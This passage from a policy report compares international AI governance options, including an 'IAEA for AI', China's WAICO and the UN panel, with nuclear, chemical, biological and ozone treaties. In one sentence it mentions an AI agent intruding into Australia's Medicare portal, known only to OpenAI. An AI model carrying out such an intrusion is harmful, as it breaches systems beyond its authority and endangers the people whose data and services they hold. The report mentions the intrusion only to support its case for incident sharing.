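The plan's timing is also a problem. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. He also says an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. With a lead of seven to nine months, even one extra year is too long, unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

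China might slow down without agreeing to, because it learns so much from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to copy it, and the gap might hardly change. The delay would affect only what China learns from released models, since it could still steal weights or hear research gossip before a release. It also wouldn't slow the companies' internal development, which worries Amodei most.

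Limiting compute would slow that development but also shrink the American lead. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same, then a doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their research compute, a lead of 6.5 months would fall to about three. If they gave up three quarters, the lead would disappear, unless China also had less to copy. This rough calculation suggests that the United States could slow down moderately, but not drastically, and still keep a lead.

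Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much total compute as China, and thinks this matters more than a few months' lead in models. Even if Chinese models caught up completely, the United States could run about nine times as many copies for research, business and defence. He acknowledges that this advantage might not hold if China pooled its compute when American companies could not, if export controls stopped working, or if the United States misjudged its lead and lost it by accident. Official estimates of the gap differ by several months, which makes the last risk hard to dismiss.

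Nobody has said how large a lead over China the United States would need before slowing down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead, and none had a clear answer. If they always want a larger lead, the United States will never slow down, however far behind China falls. If the required lead were fixed in advance, at nine months on CAISI's tests for example, Congress could at least see when it had been reached.

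## What an international AI agency would do

The alternative to waiting for a larger American lead is for the United States and China to slow down together. Each would then want someone to check that the other was slowing down. Many people who call for an international AI agency have this job in mind, but the term also covers four other jobs, most of which need much less authority.

### Five jobs for an agency

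*Scientific assessment* needs the least authority. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose volunteer scientists review published research for governments without telling them what to do. Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues proposed a similar Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The main obstacle is access to information. Climate scientists publish most of their data, but AI companies keep their strongest models and many of their test results private, so a panel that reads only published work will always be somewhat behind.

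For *standards and certification*, the model is often the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each country's aviation regulator applies them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar organisation for AI. It would set minimum standards for national AI regulators, audit each regulator and certify the countries that passed, rather than certifying companies. Members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Each state would still license its own developers, which answers part of the sovereignty objection.

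Aviation also shows that such a system relies on countries with large markets to enforce it. In 2021 US regulators decided that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of the international standards, and they barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until 2023. Mexico had a strong reason to fix the problems because its airlines needed the American market. In AI, the uncertified country might well be the United States, and few governments would want to block American AI products.

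*Inspection* is what people usually mean by an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI said in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need a similar agency for the most powerful AI projects. It would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their systems. Haydn Belfield's *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI* (2025) adds a reason for states to accept such oversight. His proposed agency would monitor national rules, and under a separate treaty only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips.

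Later, in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a milder proposal for a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum. It did not mention the UN, an omission Chesterman and Hall (2026) complained about in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*.

*Joint development* is modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil 2024) describes the most ambitious version, in which Ian Hogarth, the chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, imagined an "island", a highly secure international laboratory that would be the only place where anyone could research superintelligence. This version would also need inspectors to enforce the ban on such research everywhere else. Ho and colleagues suggested a joint project on AI safety that would not need a ban. Belfield proposed a development project run by the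 United States and its allies that would exclude China.

The last job is *sharing benefits*. The IAEA helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, and Ho and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access to advanced models. The collaborative would need money and technology worth sharing. It would also risk spreading dangerous capabilities. Sharing nuclear technology carried a similar risk. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in 1967 under a programme to share civilian nuclear technology.

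| Job | Existing model | Authority needed | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | IPCC | Almost none, though access to company data would help | Ho and colleagues |
| Standards and certification | International Civil Aviation Organization | Audits of national regulators, backed by members' trade rules | Trager and colleagues |
| Inspection | IAEA | Entry to data centres and laboratories | OpenAI (2023), Belfield |
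| Joint development | CERN | A large budget and, for the "island", a ban on other projects | Hogarth, Belfield |
| Sharing benefits | IAEA technical aid | Little, but money or models to share | Ho and colleagues |

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, worked with the UN's advisory body on AI. The International AI Agency they now propose would mostly do the first two jobs. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments train regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. Chesterman and Hall say it would not be a world government for AI or license every model. But common standards could become harder to refuse if trade came to depend on them.

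### How the IAEA works

The IAEA was founded in 1957, but most of its inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

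A state without nuclear weapons signs a *safeguards agreement* with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. At the end of a period, inspectors compare the accounts with what they can measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. It should have 105 left. If inspectors measure 104, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so this discrepancy is small. But at a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and tamper-proof seals to see whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

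Accounting works only for material that a state has declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while passing its regular inspections. The IAEA responded with the *Additional Protocol* of 1997, under which inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. Each state decides separately whether to accept it.

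If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's 35-country board, which can declare that the state has broken its agreement and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Wasil notes that the agency itself can inspect, evaluate and recommend but cannot punish. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Those permanent members are the same five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. They voluntarily open some civilian sites to the IAEA, but the agency does not check how many warheads they have. It was designed to stop more countries from getting the bomb, not to limit those that already had it. An AI agency that copied this design could probably inspect Brazil or Kenya, where nobody is training frontier models. It would have much less power over the United States and China, which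 could each veto sanctions against themselves.

### What failed in Iran, Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is similar to the IAEA, enforces a complete ban on chemical weapons, with no exception for great powers. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of another with about 12 hours' notice. By July 2023, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Both agencies have been less successful with states that hid something.

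The IAEA failed to detect nuclear facilities that Iran had built in secret, and an exile group revealed them in 2002. Inspectors then found violations, the agency referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. The sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal, in which it accepted tight limits on its nuclear program and very intrusive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. Up to this point the system had worked, though slowly.

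The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and cut back inspectors' access in 2021. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States later bombed three nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors could no longer check where it was. This time the inspectors had seen Iran building up its stock, but the political agreement that gave them access and gave Iran a reason to comply had failed.

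Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its declaration was incomplete, and inspectors at first missed part of the arsenal. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Wasil reports that Russia, Syria's ally, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Enforcement failed even though the inspectors had identified the culprit.

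The Russian case is the most relevant to AI because the suspect is a great power. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, a Russian-developed nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, and Britain blamed Moscow. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but Wasil found no official OPCW investigation of those allegations at the time. Russia had lost its seat on the organisation's Executive Council in a November 2023 vote. In the convention's first 27 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection of Russia or any other country.

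| Case | Detection | Access | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2002 to 2015 | Failed at first; exiles revealed the sites | Limited, then broad under the 2015 deal | Worked slowly, through sanctions |
| Iran after 2018 | Mostly worked until access shrank | Failed from 2021 | Failed; the deal collapsed and war followed |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Partly failed; the declaration was incomplete | Partial | Failed; Russia blocked it |
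| Russia's chemical weapons | Partly failed; the declared stockpile was not everything | Nobody demanded a challenge inspection | Failed, apart from sanctions by individual states |

Better inspectors would have helped with the first failure in Iran, but would have made little difference to the veto over Syria or the American withdrawal from the Iran deal. This suggests that an AI agency could make cheating harder to hide, though the response would still depend on what the major powers were willing to do. Wasil reaches a similar conclusion and adds that agreements can be worth having even if compliance lasts only for some decades, because researchers could use the time to make advanced AI safer.

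### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN's AI bodies do only the first of the five jobs and a little of the second. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises research, as the IPCC does, and presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July at the first meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

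The Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies and researchers compare policies. Chesterman and Hall concede that UN processes are slow but value this one because every country can take part. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, is more critical because neither body can make rules and, he says, nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He thinks this gap leaves room for other organisations, and China has already founded one.

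### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. WAICO is open to every state and covers only civilian AI.

Magliveras lists its main functions as matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these involves inspecting a developer or forbidding a training run. The agreement creates a secretariat and a Council in which every member has one vote. The Council tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting. Two thirds of the membership must attend, so if all 29 original signatories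 joined, 20 could hold a meeting and 14 could pass a decision. (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two thirds.) A member can leave with a year's notice.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both the Russian government's resolution and the agreement taking effect, so the outlet may have confused the two.

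The number of founding states had risen to 38 by August, with Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Vietnam among them. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European standards project in China, quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's population. National populations add up to closer to 40 percent, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of that total.

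No member of the G7 or the EU has signed on to WAICO, Anna Sytnik points out in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, adds that only seven of the group's 11 members have joined. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica. Washington has since drafted a warning that it could expel partners who join a competing Chinese system, which suggests that countries may find it increasingly hard to belong to both.

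### China's case and the suspicion about it

China presents WAICO as an answer to the gap between countries that build AI and countries that only use it. At the opening of the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping said the organisation responded to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that every nation needs a seat at the table. China has promised 5,000 training places to developing countries and offered 30 of those countries a weather-warning system. The UN's panel and dialogue do not provide this kind of practical help.

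When Beijing proposed the organisation in 2025, it called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and the new body a "useful supplement", as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reported. It also stressed that each member could develop AI in its own way. China's position is closer to Washington's than their speeches suggest, because both governments emphasise sovereignty and neither has publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its companies' laboratories. They disagree mainly about the UN and about American limits on chip exports, which Xi criticised in Shanghai.

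Expansión's *WAICO* (2026), a Mexican commentary, criticizes this emphasis on sovereignty, arguing that Chinese-led institutions leave less room for outside scrutiny when governments violate human rights. A member that used AI to track dissidents, for example, would face little scrutiny from WAICO.

Critics more often suspect that the organisation serves Chinese influence. Patrick Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warns of a "tech trap", in which a government that has trained its staff on Chinese models and built its systems to Chinese technical standards finds it expensive to switch suppliers. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, helps Beijing win support for the rules it prefers because the model performs close to the best American models on one index and costs much less to run.

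The founding agreement gives this suspicion some support. WAICO intends to coordinate technical standards but has no permanent independent scientific body. It can accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves, and Sytnik found no limit on the share one donor can provide. China could therefore fund most of WAICO's work and supply much of its expertise with only one of 38 votes. Preparing the standards may give experts more influence than members get from voting on them.

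But the United States also offers its technology to developing countries, hoping they will come to rely on it. Open models also reduce this dependence, because a country that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it even if it quarrels with Beijing. SESEC treats the question as open, which seems right because the organisation has hardly begun its work. The nationalities of its senior staff, its funding sources and the origin of its first standards should be better evidence than speeches.

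WAICO would have no power to limit what any developer builds, including developers in China, even if China ran it fairly. For controlling frontier AI, that may be a bigger problem than China's influence over the organization.

### An agency without the leading AI states

The obvious objection to Chesterman and Hall's plan is that an agency without the United States and China would govern little frontier AI. An opinion piece, Mail & Guardian's *Is China really a champion of the Global South?* (2026), puts the two countries' share of frontier computing power at 90 percent. If that is right, inspectors with access to every data centre elsewhere would see only a tenth of that computing power, and probably none of the largest training runs.

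The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, is a discouraging precedent. It bans nuclear weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed country has joined, and it has not eliminated any warheads. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable. A similar change in attitudes toward AI could take much longer than the pace of the technology's development allows.

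Chesterman and Hall accept that the agency will need both countries in the long run, but think neither should be able to delay its start. They would begin with states such as Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states, because waiting for everyone to agree would mean paralysis. Whether this can work depends on what the agency is meant to do.

Scientific assessment can begin without the United States or China. A panel can study models that are on sale, and American and Chinese researchers can contribute even if their governments object. The agency could also help its members investigate incidents. If ten countries each notice an odd intrusion by an AI agent, each might miss the pattern on its own, but a common register could show that the same model was behind all ten. However, the agency could not have told Australia about the intrusion into its Medicare portal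 any sooner, because only OpenAI knew of it and the company is subject to American law.

Certification could have some effect if the members' markets were large enough. The EU, India and Japan could together bar AI developers from selling to their customers unless the developers' home countries had certified safety rules. They would have to be willing to accept retaliation, which the United States would probably impose. President Trump has already threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. Belfield's plan to ration advanced chips would be even harder to carry out without US cooperation, since American companies design most of them.

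Joint development without the two leading powers would be very expensive, and the members would trail those powers for years, but it might still give them models that neither power could switch off. Inspecting frontier training seems to be the one job that the agency could not do without the two powers, because it would have almost nothing to inspect.

There is some precedent for starting before every major power is ready. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, and the treaty was useful without them. But the United States and the Soviet Union, the two strongest nuclear powers, helped write it and wanted it to succeed. The IAEA may be a better precedent for Chesterman and Hall. It already had a staff, a board and some inspection experience when the NPT gave it a much larger task in 1970. An AI agency that starts with tests and incident reports could likewise have trained people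 and agreed methods ready if the United States and China ever want a neutral inspector. However, the United States and the Soviet Union had helped found the IAEA in 1957, so they already knew the inspectors they were asking other countries to trust.

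## When arms control has worked and how far AI resembles it

The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their weapons while preparing for war with each other. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined *arms control* in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) as military cooperation between potential enemies. Two governments that don't trust each other can still share all of its possible aims: making war less likely, limiting the damage if war comes, and making preparation for war cheaper.

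States can also use arms control to seek an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) counts advantage as a third purpose, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. An AI agreement between the United States and China could serve the same purpose, and other countries would have reason to suspect that it did.

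The Soviet Union wanted to overturn the status quo, yet it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under a 1987 treaty. This is a counterexample to *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025), which argues that no meaningful agreement is possible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the status quo. These conflicting aims do help explain why such treaties are rare.

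### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because of a *transparency–security trade-off*, in which inspections that show a state is complying can also help an adversary attack it. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. If inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also leave a state open to attack, no agreement can satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

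Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most striking example. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. The CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

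Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. In each period, a secret weapons programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. S is the total value that the agreement creates, and G is what the new weapons would gain the cheating state, compared with being caught. Leaving out the discount for later periods, a state can be given enough reason to comply if

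[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the most that a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, cheating is worth 5, so the other side needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting it in each period. Inspectors are needed only if spies and satellites can't provide that chance, and the outcome then depends on whether inspectors could raise it to 44 percent without exposing too much.

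Now suppose the weapons are worth 120. Cheating is then worth 11, and no agreement can hold, because the cheating state would lose only 10 even if it were certain to be caught. But if the weapons take much longer to build, with a 1 percent chance of success in each period, cheating is worth only 0.2, and a 1 percent chance of detection is enough for an agreement to hold. Weapons that take longer to build are therefore much easier to limit. This is a bad sign for AI if a few months of secret work could produce a decisive lead.

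### Which technologies are easiest to limit

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. One theory, tested on 24 military technologies, attributes the difference to how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, only close inspection can detect cheating. When a technology is widely used, inspecting one use also reveals secrets about many others.

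| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships: treaties that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no treaties |

A technology can become easier to limit over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on missile numbers, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for satellites as for warheads. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos and its space rockets were visibly different, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the agreement, and both explanations may be right.

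Satellites became harder to limit. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989 because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

The theory places AI in the bottom right corner of the table and predicts that attempts to limit military AI will fail. It implies that rules on behaviour are a better option than limits on capability, because states can observe an attack more easily than a capability. The theory seems right about military software, since the same model might plan deliveries or air strikes. It is less clearly right about a cap on the largest training runs. Such a cap would apply to every run above a certain size, so inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones.

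But a cap on training runs would give up civilian benefits to make compliance easier to check. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers of the 1920s could have made limits on their armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. No government would have accepted the economic cost. A cap on training runs would be far less drastic than such a ban.

### The Baruch Plan and the problem of going first

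In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That June its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, beginning with uranium mines. The authority would license and inspect everything else, and no country could veto a violator's punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only when the whole system was running.

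The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and arrange controls afterwards, and it refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent and went no further.

Each country was asking the other to take the first risk. If the Soviet Union had admitted inspectors first, the United States would have learned where Soviet laboratories and factories were while it still had bombs to drop on them. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have had no proof that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. American officials worried about inspectors too. In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but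 would also reveal more American secrets.

A fairer plan might have failed as well. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Americans could not have unlearned how to make one. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because a country that stops training new models still has its old weights and its engineers' knowledge.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began a battleship race that none of them could easily afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start building any more of these ships for ten years. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than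 16 inches.

The treaty had no inspectors because it did not need them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Coe and Vaynman show from British Admiralty papers that the Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another" before long. Spies could not detect small violations, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers turned out to be heavier than the rules allowed, but violations that small could not change the balance of power. Spying also helped to produce the agreement. American codebreakers read Japan's cables during the conference and learned that Japan would accept 60 percent of the American tonnage, although it was asking for 70.

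The same governments could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain had reason to keep inspectors out because its stocks of weapons had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had revealed this, France would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

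The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, but countries competed in heavy cruisers instead, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty limited their number in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A cap on the size of AI training runs would probably shift competition in a similar way, towards better algorithms and towards running existing models on more chips.

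### Counting missiles without giving away secrets

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not keep track of these missiles because they travelled on trucks, often at night. The United States therefore demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that worked on stealth technology.

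The second round succeeded because the negotiators asked for less access. Inspectors would visit declared sites and keep a permanent watch on only one missile factory in each country. A sensor at the Soviet factory would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman conclude that both sides by then considered the risk to their security small.

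The Soviet Union could still have hidden banned SS-20 missiles at its missile bases among permitted SS-25s, which looked similar from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors could tell them apart by placing a neutron detector beside the missile's container. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through the container, and the SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's one. The readings showed which missile was inside but revealed very little about how its warheads worked.

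By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

The START I treaty of 1991 applied similar methods to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and both had met the limits by December 2001. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice. Their hosts then opened its nose and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted them by the bumps in the cover. Bombers were even simpler to check. The United States cut up old B-52s and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for Russian satellites to photograph.

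Inspectors could look at only a small sample of the missiles, which was enough because cheating had to be widespread to matter. Suppose a country puts extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors check ten missiles at random each year. The chance of finding at least one violation in the first year is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

and after three years it is about 96 percent. Sampling works much less well if a single violation is dangerous. If one of 200 data centres is training a forbidden model, ten random visits have only a 5 percent chance of including it.

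### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons. Each side could deploy 1,550 long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they did not resume. The two governments then had to rely mostly on their own intelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, a US compliance report found that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, which inspections might have confirmed or ruled out.

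In September 2025 Russia offered to keep New START's limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called the same day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on one. The expiry ended nearly half a century of treaties between the United States and Russia, as Good Authority's *Good to Know* points out. The two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, according to RFE/RL.

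The main obstacle now is disagreement over who should take part. The United States wants China in any new treaty, but China says its arsenal is too small for that. Russia wants to count British and French weapons. In October a Kremlin spokesman called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous", according to the Vietnamese report *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* (VietNamNet). Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen in November. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, but such a statement does not limit any weapons.

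New START is a discouraging precedent for AI. It lapsed when relations between the United States and Russia broke down, even though its methods had worked for years, the weapons were easy to count and everyone understood the danger.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969, partly because its officials saw little military use for such weapons. It therefore thought it was risking little by joining the treaty.

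The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then violated it. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western agencies suspected violations but had little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

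Satellites could not help, because a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. Inspectors would have done better, but governments have never agreed to accept them. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia let British and American teams into some civilian institutes but not into its main military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheating and expose American biodefence work and company secrets.

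The convention has probably still done some good, since hardly any government now defends having biological weapons. But states could not safely rely on it for protection in the 1980s.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these treaties, the Montreal Protocol, restricted industrial chemicals rather than weapons. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade. Developing countries got ten more years, and from 1991 a fund paid for their new equipment. Members also stopped buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, so staying out became expensive.

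Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries ended nearly all production of CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. Researchers could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government took action.

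CFCs were an unusually easy problem. A few large companies made most of them and could also sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its use even if nobody else did, so the main powers had little reason to cheat.

The protocol's procedure for tightening limits would also suit a fast-moving technology. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind everyone without further ratification, though in practice members have decided by consensus. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in 1988, so the United States has accepted this kind of delegated authority when the subject was narrow and the benefit was clear.

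### How AI compares

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) observes that AI combines the risks of several earlier problems. Unrestricted development might lead to human extinction, as it might with nuclear and biological weapons, and restrictions could greatly reduce short-term economic growth, as they could with environmental damage.

| | Frontier AI | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
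|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical bottleneck** | Advanced chips, from very few makers | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Almost none; ordinary laboratory equipment | Chemical plants of a few large companies |
| **Visibility** | Large data centres are easy to see, but not what they compute | Silos and large plants are easy to see; small secret plants are not | Very low | High; emissions show up in the air |
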